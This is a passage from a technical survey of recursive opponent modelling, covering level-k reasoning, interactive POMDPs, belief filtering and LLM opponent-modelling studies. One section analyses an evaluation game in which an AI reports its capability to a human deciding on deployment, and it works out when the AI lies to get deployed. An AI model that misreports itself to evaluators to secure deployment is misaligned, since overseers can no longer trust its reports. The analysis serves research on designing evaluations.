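The choice of depth depends first on the people or programs being modelled. If the evidence suggests they reason at level 2, an agent who wants to do well against them should usually reason at level 3. Kneeland's results suggest that three or four levels are enough to model most people in an unfamiliar game, but Alaoui and Penta's suggest going deeper when the stakes are high or the opponents have a reputation for cleverness. If the opponents' levels vary, the cognitive hierarchy model's weighted average is safer than assuming a single level.

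Computing time is another limit, since the number of nested models grows exponentially with depth. Vidal and Durfee (1995), in *Recursive Agent Modeling Using Limited Rationality*, propose expanding a nested model only if the expected gain exceeds the loss from the time it takes. They measure the gain as the difference in expected payoff between the agent's new action and its old one, using the improved forecast for both. Suppose Alice has a fast runner and expects a pitch-out with probability 0.2, so that stealing seems worth 3.2. After another level of reasoning, she is certain that Bob will pitch out. Stealing is now worth 0 and holding is worth 2, so she holds. Her expected payoff has dropped from 3.2 to 2, but the extra level has gained her 2, because without it she would have stolen and got nothing. If the new forecast had not changed her decision, the extra level would have gained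 her nothing and used up time.

Vidal and Durfee tried this on a task in which four predators try to surround a randomly moving prey on a grid:

| Method | Average nested models expanded | Average time to catch the prey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 1 | never caught |
| 2 levels | 4 | 23.4 |
| 3 levels | 13 | 22.4 |
| 4 levels | 40 | 17.3 |
| Selective expansion | 4.2 | 18.5 |
| No modelling, each predator approaches the prey directly | none | 42.0 |

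Selective expansion came close to the four-level result with about a tenth of the work. But it relied on a table of earlier solutions to estimate what each expansion would reveal, and Vidal and Durfee had built that table by running the full method to three or four levels. The method therefore reduces total work only if similar situations come up often enough to make up for the work of building the table.

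When time allows, the modeller should also solve the game at several neighbouring depths and with more than one rule for the lowest level. If the recommended action stays the same, as it did for Robot 1, the exact stopping point doesn't matter. If it keeps changing, as in the baseball game, adding levels won't settle which action to take, and the modeller needs to assign probabilities to the opponent's possible levels instead. With a slow runner and the random level-0 rule, Alice should hold unless she is more than 80% sure that Bob is at one of the levels that save the pitch.

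## Solving the model when agents believe different things

To predict what agents will do, the modeller must specify their beliefs and also choose a solution concept, a rule that derives strategies from beliefs and payoffs. When agents hold inconsistent beliefs, the available concepts can produce very different strategies, mainly because they treat imaginary opponents differently.

### The evaluation game

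Foxabbott and colleagues illustrate the problem with a human deciding whether to deploy an AI system. The system's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The AI knows its capability and reports it as "low" or "high", truthfully or not. It gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if she doesn't. The human can also see the true capability, because she is only checking whether the AI is honest. She gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying.

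The AI has misunderstood the exercise. It believes that the human is screening for dangerous capability, that she sees only the report, and that all this is common knowledge. These are her payoffs from deployment in each version:

| Capability | Report | Honesty check (true) | Capability screening (the AI's belief) |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | "low" | 1 | 1 |
| low | "high" | −5 | 1 |
| high | "low" | −5 | −5 |
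| high | "high" | 1 | −5 |

If the honesty check were common knowledge, the AI would report truthfully, the human would always deploy it, and both would get 1.

Foxabbott and colleagues represent the misunderstanding with an incomplete-information MAID. It consists of a set of agents, a set of subjective models, and a label for the model that is correct. Each subjective model combines an ordinary MAID with every agent's probabilities over the subjective models, and every agent must be certain of its own beliefs. The evaluation game needs two:

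| Subjective model | The human is certain of | The AI is certain of |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty (correct) | Honesty | Screening |
| Screening | Screening | Screening |

The *Honesty* model refers to both models, and *Screening* refers only to itself. The real human, the evaluator, therefore understands that the AI mistakenly believes it faces a different human, the screener, who doesn't exist. No common prior fits these beliefs, since it would have to assign probability zero to the true model.

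A policy in this framework covers every observation that an agent could make in any of the models, even those it considers impossible. The human's policy therefore has two parts, one for the evaluator, who sees the capability and the report, and one for the screener, who sees only the report. The screener has four possible plans. Her expected payoffs depend on how the AI reports:

| Screener's plan | AI is honest | AI always reports "low" | AI always reports "high" | AI always lies |
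|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy after either report | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Deploy only after "low" | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Deploy only after "high" | −0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, deploying after either report is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, whatever the AI does.

### Nash equilibrium with fixed beliefs

The interim stage of a game begins once the agents have their beliefs. In an interim Nash equilibrium, each real agent's policy is a best response to the other's, according to that agent's own beliefs. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists if the models and actions are finite and the agents remember their earlier observations and choices.

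However, they object that this condition doesn't constrain the screener. The evaluator is certain that she isn't a screener, so the screener's part of the policy doesn't affect the payoff she expects. In their example, the screener acts at random, the AI always reports "low", and the evaluator deploys only after an honest report. This is an equilibrium, because a random screener makes every report equally good for the AI. But a rational screener who expected the AI always to report "low" would deploy after that report and get 0.4. The AI believes the screening game is common knowledge, so it has no reason to expect the screener to act at random.

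If the screener acts at random, the AI's best responses include honest reporting, constant lying and everything in between. The evaluator deploys only after honest reports, so the actual deployment rate can be anything from 0 to 1. Interim Nash equilibrium therefore predicts nothing about the AI's reports in this game.

### Bayesian equilibrium

Bayesian equilibrium requires every type, including the screener, to play a best response in every possible situation. If the AI always reports "low", she must deploy after "low", so the AI can no longer expect her to act at random.

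Foxabbott and colleagues don't extend this concept to their diagrams, because it belongs to a stage before the agents have learned their types, and the diagrams don't represent that stage. This seems to be only a matter of definition. Their existence proof for finite games uses no probabilities from that stage, so a modeller can impose the same condition directly on each subjective model. Halpern and Rêgo do something similar in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*. Their generalized Nash equilibrium has a separate strategy for each combination of a player and a game that the player may believe in. They prove that one exists by treating each combination as a separate player in one large game, and the proof also covers players with no common prior.

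In every Bayesian equilibrium of the evaluation game, the AI assigns probability 1 to deployment. Deployment is worth 0.4 to the screener on average over the reports she receives, so she must strictly prefer to deploy after at least one report, and the AI can always send that report.

But the equilibrium doesn't determine which report it is. Suppose the screener deploys after "high" and refuses after "low". The AI then always reports "high", and since the screener never sees "low", her plan to refuse doesn't lower her payoff. The evaluator would deploy this AI only when its capability was high, which is a tenth of the time. If the AI always reports "low" instead, the evaluator deploys it nine times in ten. Some equilibria with random reports give deployment rates between these two.

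Bayesian equilibrium therefore resolves only half of the objection. It makes the screener rational, but it requires the AI to forecast her plan correctly. Two real players might learn to forecast each other from experience, but the AI can't learn about the screener by playing this game because she isn't in it.

Requiring good decisions after unexpected events removes some of the extra equilibria. In an example from Halpern and Rêgo, player A can end the game, which gives both players 1, or pass the move to B. If B then goes across, A gets 0 and B gets 2. If he goes down, A gets 2 and B gets 3. A thinks there is a probability *p* that B is unaware that he can go down. If an aware B would go down, passing gives A an expected payoff of 2(1 − *p*), so she should pass when *p* is below ½. For every *p* there is also an equilibrium in which she ends the game because she expects even an aware B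 to go across. Planning to go across does not lower B's payoff in this equilibrium, since he never gets to move.

A sequential equilibrium requires every decision to be optimal, even one that the strategies never reach, given suitable beliefs about how the player got there. This requirement would make an aware B go down. *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007) proves that sequential equilibria exist in games with awareness. But in the evaluation game, the requirement doesn't rule out an AI that always reports "high", because the screener can justify refusing after an unexpected "low" by believing that only a high-capability system would send it.

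### Informational equilibrium

Novikov and colleagues reach a similar solution for agents who are certain of their beliefs. In their informational equilibrium, as before, every real and phantom agent chooses a best response to the actions it expects. Agents with the same awareness must also choose the same action.

The screener is a phantom agent who also has an AI in mind. Because the real AI takes the screening game to be common knowledge, the AI she imagines has the same awareness as the real one and must act the same way. This leaves three agents to solve for: the evaluator, the AI and the screener. If they don't randomise, the AI always reports "low" in some equilibria and always reports "high" in the others.

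An informational equilibrium may not exist if agents must choose single actions. For instance, the baseball managers' open disagreement has none, because each manager has to randomise. The modeller can avoid this problem by counting mixed strategies as actions.

Novikov calls an informational equilibrium stable if agents observe the results they expected. The equilibria here are not stable, because an AI that always reports "low" is certain it will be deployed, but the evaluator refuses to deploy it whenever its capability is high. If she happened to test only low-capability systems, they would all be deployed as they expected and have no reason to doubt that she was screening for capability.

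### Recursive best response

Foxabbott and colleagues solve the model by recursive best response on a finite hierarchy of diagrams. At depth 0, an agent's model fixes the policies of all the others, leaving an ordinary single-agent decision problem. A model of depth *k* gives the agents beliefs over models of depth *k* − 1 or lower. The modeller works upward from depth 0, replacing each agent's beliefs with the policy found for it. If an agent makes several decisions, the modeller solves the last one first.

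They use a hierarchy of depth 3 for the evaluation game. They assume the AI thinks the screener expects honest reports, perhaps because she doesn't regard the AI as an agent that maximises its payoff.

1. The screener expects "low" to mean low capability and "high" to mean high capability. Deploying is worth 1 to her after "low" and −5 after "high", so she deploys only after "low".
2. The AI expects this. It always reports "low" and is certain that the human will deploy it.
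3. The evaluator knows what the AI wants and expects it always to report "low". She compares the report with the true capability and deploys only if they match.

The AI therefore expects a payoff of 1 but gets 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 on average, and the evaluator gets 0.9. If the AI had understood the exercise, both would have got 1, so the misunderstanding lowers the AI's average payoff by 0.2 and the evaluator's by 0.1.

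A finite recursion always ends, but this result depends on what the screener expects at the lowest level. Suppose she expects the AI to be honest with probability *h*, whatever its capability. She deploys after "low" if 0.9*h* exceeds 0.5(1 − *h*), so *h* must be above 5/14, or about 0.36. Similarly, she deploys after "high" if *h* is below 9/14, or about 0.64.

| Honesty the screener expects | Screener deploys after | AI reports | Actual deployment rate |
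|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.64 | "low" only | always "low" | 0.9 |
| Between 0.36 and 0.64 | either report | anything | 0 to 1 |
| Below 0.36 | "high" only | always "high" | 0.1 |

In the middle row, the AI is indifferent, so the recursion has many solutions. This row includes the usual level-0 assumption of random choice, where *h* is 0.5. The published solution depends on the screener taking reports more or less at face value, which is reasonable if reports have an established meaning.

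The definition also doesn't determine how an agent responds to an observation that the agent thought had probability zero. Foxabbott and colleagues require every observation an agent might face to be possible in some model the agent believes in, but they count an observation as possible if the model lists it as a value. If the screener expects the AI always to report "low", then "high" is still listed but has probability zero, so her expected payoff given "high" is undefined. The modeller has to add a small chance of a "high" report or specify her response to it.

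Foxabbott and colleagues argue that recursive best response respects common knowledge of rationality, which seems too strong. Every agent with beliefs chooses a best response, but the honest AI at the bottom doesn't, since a high-capability system would do better by lying to this screener. The real AI therefore thinks the screener is wrong about the AI's rationality. In the original infinite model, the AI at the bottom has the same beliefs as the real AI, so informational equilibrium would require the two to behave alike.

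### Interim correlated rationalizability

Another approach is to keep the agents rational but stop requiring them to forecast each other correctly. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007), in *Interim correlated rationalizability*, define a concept of this kind, ICR for short. A forecast is a probability distribution over the facts, the other agents' types and their actions. Every type starts with all its actions. In each round, a type keeps an action only if it is a best response to some forecast that meets two conditions:

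- The forecast gives positive probability only to actions that the other types still have.
- Summed over the others' actions, its probabilities equal the type's own beliefs about the facts and the others' types.

The actions that survive every round are exactly those consistent with common certainty of the type space and of everyone's rationality, where certainty means belief with probability 1. The definition does not require a common prior, and in a finite game every type has at least one surviving action.

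To apply ICR to the evaluation game, we treat each complete plan as an action. The screener may forecast any pattern of reports, as long as she gives high capability a total probability of 0.1. Under every such forecast, deploying whatever the report is worth 0.4 to her and never deploying is worth 0, so ICR eliminates the plan never to deploy. Her other three plans survive because each is a best response to at least one column of the earlier table.

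After this elimination, the AI can infer that each of the screener's remaining plans leads to deployment after at least one of the reports. So whatever probabilities it gives those plans, at least one report offers it at least an even chance of deployment. But the AI may still believe that she deploys only after "low", or that she deploys only after "high", so neither report can be eliminated and the process stops.

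ICR also does little to restrict the evaluator. If she is sure that the AI will report "low", planning to deploy after a false "high" doesn't lower her expected payoff. In *Cursed Rationalizability*, Cohen and Li (2026) encounter an extreme version of this problem in a game where a buyer makes an offer for a company and only the seller knows its value. ICR rules out nothing there, since any offer is a best response to a seller who always refuses. They therefore use a cautious refinement, which first removes every action that isn't a best response to any forecast giving positive probability to everything the others might do. In the evaluation game, a cautious evaluator deploys after every honest report and refuses after every dishonest one, but the AI's reports remain unrestricted.

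To narrow those down, the modeller can limit what the agents may believe. Battigalli, Di Tillio and colleagues (2009) relate ICR to Δ-rationalizability, which adds such limits. Suppose the AI is certain that the screener is cautious and that she considers a high-capability system at least as likely as a low-capability one to report "high". A report of "low" then can't make her more worried than she was before, so she deploys after it. The AI is therefore certain of deployment if it reports "low", and would report "high" only if it were certain of deployment after that report too. This gives nearly the same prediction as the recursion without requiring the screener to expect complete honesty.

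The "correlated" in ICR means that a forecast may link other people's actions to facts they can't observe. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, two players can each bet on a fair coin that neither has seen. Betting costs 1 whether or not the other player bets, and if both bet, the coin determines which of them pays the other 3. A player who expects the opponent to bet only when the opponent would lose has an expected payoff from betting of ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5, so betting is rationalizable for both. If forecasts had to treat the opponent's choice as independent of the coin, the expected payoff from betting would always be −1. Dekel and colleagues argue for allowing the correlation because a player who doesn't know what determines the other's choice need not consider it independent of the facts.

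ICR also limits recursive solutions. Cohen and Li note that level-*k* play always survives *k* rounds of elimination, whatever the lowest level does. The same argument applies to recursive best response, because each level responds to actions that survived the previous round.

### What modellers can compute

Each step of the elimination is a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. The unknowns are the probabilities in the forecast, and the conditions on them are linear. For example, testing the screener's plan never to deploy means searching for a forecast under which 0 is at least as good as 0.4, and there is none. Cohen and Li use this to show that elimination takes polynomial time for their concept, which applies ICR to a game with averaged payoffs. Ordinary ICR has the same structure.

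Their concept describes people who ignore what others' actions reveal about the facts. A screener who did this would assign a probability of 0.1 to high capability after either report, so she would deploy after both. An AI that expected this would have no reason to prefer one report to the other.

Equilibria are harder to compute. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for approximate Bayesian equilibria in games with two players, two actions per type and a common prior. In the equilibria it finds, no type can gain more than 0.191 by switching actions, when its payoffs run from 0 to 1. For the AI in the evaluation game, an error of that size would be as bad as a 0.19 drop in its chance of deployment.

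A designer may want to know what behaviour could result from any information the agents might have. For games with a common prior, Gossner and Veiel's *Direct Representations for Interim Correlated Rationalizability* shows that the designer can search a countable set of records, each listing which actions a type loses and when, instead of all possible type spaces. A player with *k* actions needs at most 2*k* conditions per type. Finite models can also approximate the resulting distribution of facts and surviving actions as closely as the designer wants. These results would help an evaluator whose AI might have different information from hers, but not one whose AI has a fundamentally different view of the exercise.

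### Choosing a solution concept

The predictions for the evaluation game differ widely:

| Solution concept | What the AI may expect from the screener | AI's reports | Actual deployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Nash equilibrium | any behaviour | anything | 0 to 1 |
| Bayesian equilibrium | a best response to the AI's actual policy | always "low", always "high" or some mixtures | 0.1 to 0.9 |
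| Informational equilibrium, single actions | the same | always "low" or always "high" | 0.9 or 0.1 |
| Recursive best response, honest lowest level | a best response to honest reports | always "low" | 0.9 |
| ICR with caution | any plan except never to deploy | anything | 0 to 1 |

Interim Nash equilibrium is useful for checking whether the real agents would want to change their policies, given their forecasts, but it shouldn't be used to work out those forecasts when some opponents are imaginary.

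Bayesian equilibrium suits agents whose forecasts come from experience. For example, an AI that had been through many real capability screenings might accurately predict how screeners respond but mistake an honesty check for another screening. The modeller should still look for other equilibria and check what each one assumes about reports that nobody sends. Informational equilibrium is a simpler alternative when agents are certain of their beliefs and the graph of phantoms is small.

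Recursive best response is usually more realistic for an agent facing an unfamiliar situation, as long as the modeller has evidence about the lowest level. In the evaluation game, the modeller has to estimate how much honesty the AI thinks a screener would expect. If the estimate is close to 0.64, the prediction isn't reliable.

An evaluator who needs a guarantee should start with ICR and add only the limits on beliefs that she can defend. Without such limits, she can't rule out any pattern of reports from the AI. Her own rule of deploying only after an honest report is still her best choice, whatever the AI believes.

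## Updating beliefs about other agents during play

The solution concepts above treat the agents' beliefs as fixed and predict a single round of play. When the same agents play repeatedly, each can use the other's actions to revise its model of the other.

Suppose Alice and Bob play rock-paper-scissors for one point a round, and Bob considers two models of Alice. In the first, she follows a pattern in which rock comes next. In the second, she expects him to spot the pattern and play paper, so she plays scissors. Each model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the move it predicts and 0.1 to each of the other two.

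By Bayes' rule, a model's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the probability of Alice's move under that model. Scissors is eight times as likely under the second model, so each time Alice plays it, the odds in favour of that model increase eightfold. If Bob starts with equal odds, his probability that Alice is second-guessing him rises to 8/9 after one scissors and 64/65 after two.

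Whether this changes Bob's move depends on his initial probability for the pattern. If his current probability is *w*, paper is worth 1.4*w* − 0.7 and rock is worth 0.7(1 − *w*), so paper is better only when *w* is above 2/3. If he starts at equal odds, he should play rock from the start, which is worth 0.35. If he starts out 95% sure of the pattern, he plays paper and switches to rock after the second scissors.

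| Scissors seen | Second-guessing, from equal odds | Bob's best move | Second-guessing, from 0.05 | Bob's best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | rock | 0.05 | paper |
| 1 | 0.89 | rock | 0.30 | paper |
| 2 | 0.98 | rock | 0.77 | rock |

Both of these models stay the same throughout the game. Usually, though, Alice learns from her own observations, so Bob has to update his model of her while she is updating her beliefs.

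### Interactive POMDPs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard model of a single agent who acts repeatedly without seeing the state of the world directly. It specifies how actions change the state, how likely each observation is in each state, and what the agent gains or loses. The agent keeps a probability distribution over states and updates it after every action and observation. An ordinary POMDP represents any other agents only as noise in how the state changes.

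Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, replaced the noise with explicit models. In their interactive POMDP, Bob has beliefs about interactive states, which are pairs (*s*, *m*) where *s* is the physical state and *m* is a model of Alice.

As in the Recursive Modeling Method, a model of Alice can be a simple rule or an intentional model, which here consists of a belief and a frame. The frame contains everything else that determines her choices, including her payoffs, her available actions and how well she can observe the world. Her belief may be about interactive states that contain models of Bob. To stop the regress, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give each agent a finite level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats others as noise. An agent at level *l* models others as being at level *l* − 1 or lower.

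Bob can't observe Alice's model or change it directly. He can only infer it from the effects of her actions, which he may not see clearly either. After he acts and observes *o*_B, his new belief is

*b*′(*s*′, *m*′) = β Σ *b*(*s*, *m*) · P(*a*_A | *m*) · T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · O_B(*o*_B | *s*′, *a*) · O_A(*o*_A | *s*′, *a*) · τ(*m*′ | *m*, *a*_A, *o*_A).

The sum runs over the earlier states *s*, the earlier models *m*, Alice's possible actions *a*_A and her possible observations *o*_A. The pair of agents' actions is *a*, T gives the probabilities of the new state, and O_B and O_A give the probabilities of each agent's observation. The factor τ is 1 if an Alice with model *m* who did *a*_A and observed *o*_A would end up with model *m*′, and 0 otherwise. The constant β makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

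For each earlier state and model, Bob therefore does the following:

1. He solves the model to find out what that Alice would have done. If several actions are equally good for her, he gives them equal probabilities.
2. He works out how both actions together would have changed the state.
3. For everything Alice might have observed next, he carries out her belief update for her. If she models Bob, her update includes an update by the Bob she imagines, and so on down to level 0.
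4. He weights each result by how likely it made his own observation.

The third step distinguishes this from the rock-paper-scissors example. Bob learns about Alice from what she does and also from thinking about what she has probably seen.

### The tiger problem

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the update with a two-person version of a well-known puzzle, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. In each round, an agent can open a door or listen. The payoff is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger door and −1 for listening. An agent that listens hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85. With one round left, an agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is.

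When there are two agents, each has its own payoffs, but if either opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door for the next round. An agent that listens also hears a creak from the left, a creak from the right or silence. This signal correctly indicates which door the other agent opened, if any, with probability 0.9.

Suppose Bob has no idea where the tiger is and knows that Alice has no idea either. He listens, and hears a growl from the left and no creak. Alice gave each side a probability of 0.5, so she would have lost 45 on average by opening a door, and Bob is certain that she listened too. Her probability for "left" is now 0.85 if she heard a growl from the left and 0.15 if she heard one from the right. Before taking his own observation into account, Bob gives the four combinations of the tiger's position and Alice's probability the values in the third column. He then multiplies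 the values for the tiger being on the left by 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 and those for the right by 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135, and rescales them all to sum to 1.

| Tiger | Alice's probability of "left" | Before Bob's observation | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Bob is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left. He has heard only silence from Alice, but he raises his probability that she leans the same way from 0.5 to 0.745, because the growl he heard is evidence about the growl she heard.

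Bob needs to keep track of Alice because she can make his information worthless. Suppose he is later 97% sure the tiger is on the left and thinks Alice is equally likely to listen or to open the right-hand door. He listens and hears another growl from the left. If he hears no creak, he becomes 99% sure and should open the right-hand door. If he also hears a creak on the right, Alice has probably opened that door and the tiger has probably moved, so his confidence drops to 86% and he should keep listening.

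An ordinary POMDP can't follow Alice in this way. If Bob considers every belief of hers equally likely, he assigns probability 0.1 to her being more than 90% sure of the left side, and 0.1 to her being that sure of the right. With one round left, he therefore expects her to open each door with probability 0.1 and to listen with probability 0.8. An agent who treats her as noise keeps these figures for the whole game. In the interactive version, after Bob listens for one round and hears a growl from the left and no creak, he predicts that with two rounds left Alice will listen with probability 0.966, open the left door with probability 0.009 and open the right one with probability 0.025. Modelling her changing beliefs doesn't raise Bob's expected payoff in the last round, when she can no longer affect him, but Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi find that it does with two rounds to go, and by more with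 three.

### The cost of keeping models

The computation needed to solve an interactive POMDP grows for three reasons. If Bob considers at most *M* models at each level, solving his problem at level *l* is equivalent to solving on the order of *Mˡ* ordinary POMDPs. Each model can also split into several, one for each observation Alice might make. The tiger problem has six possible observations, so one model can become six after one round, and fifty models can become 10,800 after three. Finally, the number of plans Bob must compare grows with the number of rounds he looks ahead, because each plan must specify what to do after every sequence of observations.

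Merging models helps with the second problem. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2014) treats two models as behaviourally equivalent if they have the same solution, so that Alice would act the same way under both, now and after every later observation. Bob can then keep one of them and give it their combined probability without changing his own best plan. For example, a model in which Alice is 1% sure that the tiger is on the left may well lead to the same plan as one in which she is 5% sure. In a different test problem, where a drone pursues a fugitive, merging reduced thirty models of the fugitive to sixteen.

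A cruder version groups models that give the same next action, so there are never more groups than actions. This is an approximation, since models in the same group may give different actions later. The table gives running times for the tiger problem on a 2 GHz computer with 2 GB of memory.

| Level | Rounds | No merging | Exact merging | Merging by next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5.8 s | 0.47 s | 0.42 s |
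| 1 | 8 | out of memory | 10.5 s | 1.6 s |
| 1 | 14 | out of memory | 2 h 4 min | 15 min |
| 2 | 3 | 3 min 24 s | 11 s | 3.1 s |
| 2 | 10 | out of memory | 2 h 48 min | 17 min |

Exact merging keeps the problem manageable for longer, but computing times still rise steeply. Doshi, Zeng and Chen (2009), in *Graphical Models for Interactive POMDPs*, instead fix the number of models in advance. They group models with similar beliefs and keep a few representatives from each group. Their diagrams extend Gal and Pfeffer's networks, which describe a single play, by adding a link that carries the models of the other agent from one round to the next.

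Sampling avoids listing all the models. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, represent Bob's belief by a set of particles, each a guess at the tiger's position and Alice's belief. They move each particle forward by working out what Alice would do and might hear if the guess were right, weight it by how well it fits Bob's observation, and then draw a new set of the original size in proportion to the weights. In the example above, two particles split into four, and the last column of the table gives their rescaled weights.

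With 500 particles, one update at level 1 took 0.15 seconds, compared with 21.7 seconds for a method of similar accuracy that covers all possible beliefs with a regular grid. At level 2, the times were 2 minutes 23 seconds and 34 minutes 40 seconds. Updates take longer at level 2 because every particle there contains its own set of particles. Sampling therefore reduces the time needed at each level, but the total still grows exponentially with the number of levels.

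All these figures assume that Bob knows Alice's frame and is unsure only of her beliefs. In *Bayes-Adaptive Interactive POMDPs*, Ng, Boakye and colleagues (2012) let agents learn how actions change the state and how reliable observations are. The agent counts how often each change and each observation has occurred and uses the proportions as estimates. But it can't see the states or the other agent's observations, so it has to keep beliefs about the counts too. By Ng and colleagues' formula, ten rounds of a problem with two states and six observations can produce about 36 million combinations of states and counts, compared with four combinations of states in the ordinary interactive version. In their preliminary tests on the tiger problem, the learning agent earned more than one that started from the same estimates and never revised them.

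### Filtering infinitely nested beliefs

Interactive POMDPs cut off the hierarchy of nested beliefs at a finite level. In *Multi-Agent Filtering with Infinitely Nested Beliefs*, Zettlemoyer, Milch and Kaelbling (2008) showed how to update the whole infinite hierarchy, under much stronger assumptions. The agents cooperate, and they have common knowledge of how the world works and how each agent's beliefs determine its actions. Their beliefs then differ only because of their private observations.

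Their filter keeps a set of trajectories, which record the states and everyone's actions so far, and a set of possible histories for each agent, which record what that agent has done and observed. It also stores the probability of each trajectory given each history, and of each history given each trajectory. To find out what Bob thinks Alice believes, the filter starts from Bob's history, finds the trajectories consistent with it, and then the histories Alice might have had in those trajectories. Repeating these steps gives beliefs of any order without writing down the infinite sequence.

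The difficulty is that trajectories and histories multiply over time. Three reductions keep the sets small without changing any belief about the present:

- The filter drops a trajectory or history if everyone agrees that it is impossible.
- It merges two histories of the same agent if they lead to the same beliefs about the trajectories.
- If the agents all have the same probabilities for the current state, whatever they have seen, it starts again from those probabilities and forgets the past.

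In another variant of the tiger problem, only one agent can hear the tiger and only the other can open doors. The first agent sends a signal when it is more than 80% sure where the tiger is. Only the number of roars from each side matters, so the 1,024 possible sequences of ten roars reduce to eleven cases. When the second agent opens a door, both agents know that the tiger has moved to a random side, so the filter can start again. Every update takes a fraction of a second, however long the game lasts. Zettlemoyer and colleagues found that all three reductions are necessary for this, because the running time grows exponentially without them.

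The representation therefore stays small and exact only if the task keeps giving the agents chances to merge or forget. In a second test, two robots pushed boxes around a small grid, and a robot's action sometimes failed without the other robot knowing. The exact filter could not get past the fifth step. Keeping only the 100 most likely sequences made the problem manageable but introduced some error. The filter also solved a version of the puzzle about the messy diners exactly for up to ten people, taking a few seconds per step. When people sometimes misperceived each other's faces, it had to discard unlikely histories with only five people.

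Zettlemoyer and colleagues derive all the beliefs from one shared model, so their filter can't represent the baseball managers' open disagreement or Bob's uncertainty about how Alice reasons. An interactive POMDP can represent that uncertainty, as well as disagreement down to its lowest level of nesting.

### Ten rock-paper-scissors programs

Gal and Pfeffer's 2008 paper contains an early test of learning how an opponent reasons. In a competition between rock-paper-scissors programs, those that played the equilibrium strategy of choosing each move a third of the time finished in the middle because they broke even against everyone. The winner, Iocaine Powder, allowed for an opponent that was following a pattern, trying to detect one, or trying to exploit a program that detects patterns.

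Gal and Pfeffer built a network of influence diagrams on the same idea. A predictor guesses Alice's next move from the history of play. In one block, Alice makes the predicted move. In a second, she expects Bob to counter that move and plays whatever beats his counter. In a third, she expects Bob to counter her move from the second block, and again plays whatever beats his counter. If the prediction is rock, Alice plays rock in the first block, scissors in the second and paper in the third. In a fourth block she would play rock again, so three blocks cover every pure response to the prediction.

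Bob doesn't know how likely each block is or how the predictor works, so the program learns both during the match. It starts with random values and updates them using online expectation-maximisation. This method estimates which block probably produced each move, then adjusts the values to make the observed moves more likely. After every round, Bob plays a best response to the current estimate.

Gal and Pfeffer played this program against the top ten entries from the first competition, in ten matches of 3,000 rounds each. It beat all ten in every match, including the entries that tried to second-guess their opponents. It did best against programs that predicted a single next move from a pattern and did not allow for the possibility that their opponent was modelling them.

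However, the opponents played under two handicaps. Iocaine Powder normally switches to random play when it is losing, which limits its losses because nobody can expect to gain against random play. Gal and Pfeffer turned this off so they could see whether their program could learn how Iocaine Powder reasons. They also limited the opponents' memory to the last 100 rounds. Their own program used only the last four, so it had less information, but the opponents were not designed for a short memory. The experiment supports the claim that a program can learn how many steps ahead its opponent reasons, but it doesn't show that Gal and Pfeffer's program would have won the original competition.

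### Learned models of other agents

Recent systems often learn to respond to other agents without explicit belief updates. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) trained agents for a cooking game in which two players must agree on one of three recipes without talking. They wrote several level-0 policies by hand, trained level-1 partners to adapt to them, then trained a level-2 agent with those partners. A neural network that summarises the history of play replaces the update formula above.

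Each level stays frozen while the next one trains. This prevents the agents from developing private signals that work only with their training partners, a common problem when agents learn together. The level-2 agent did better than existing methods when paired with new adaptive partners and with the 25 people in a user study. The design assumes that partners adapt by reasoning about the agent at level 1, which some people may not do.

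Language models can also adapt to an opponent, but it is harder to tell what they have learned. In *Readable Minds* (2026), language-model agents playing long sessions of poker built detailed written models of their opponents, but only if they had memory that lasted between hands. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared people and language models at repeated rock-paper-scissors. It used AlphaEvolve, a program-search system, to look for programs that described each player's choices. The programs for the leading language models tracked the opponent in a more sophisticated way than the programs for people.

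But a description can fit a player's choices without matching how the player makes them. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) avoids this problem by using programmed opponents that update nested beliefs by known rules, so their beliefs can be determined exactly. The game is hide-and-seek with two places, and the seeker wins by choosing the same place as the hider.

When Xie and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 what the opponent expected it to do, its answers had an average squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for always answering 0.5. In a separate set of 54 decisions, replacing the model's estimate with the opponent's true belief raised the share of best replies from 66.7% to 96.3%. GPT-5.4 could apply the opponent's update rules almost perfectly when it knew them, but it was weak at working out the opponent's beliefs from the history of play.

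Smaller models can learn to play better and still predict their opponents poorly. Training Qwen2.5-7B to choose good moves raised its average score as seeker from −13.5 to 2.3 over 50 rounds. A variant that also learned to name the opponent's strategy and next move played better too. In a small test, its forecasts of the opponent's action were more accurate than before training, but less accurate than a constant forecast of 0.5. Training directly on the opponent's action probabilities worked well when the model was given the opponent's type. Without that information, its squared error was more than four times as large. Leaving the information out of half the training examples reduced that error by about a third, though forecasts got worse for the simplest type of opponent.

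### How updating fails

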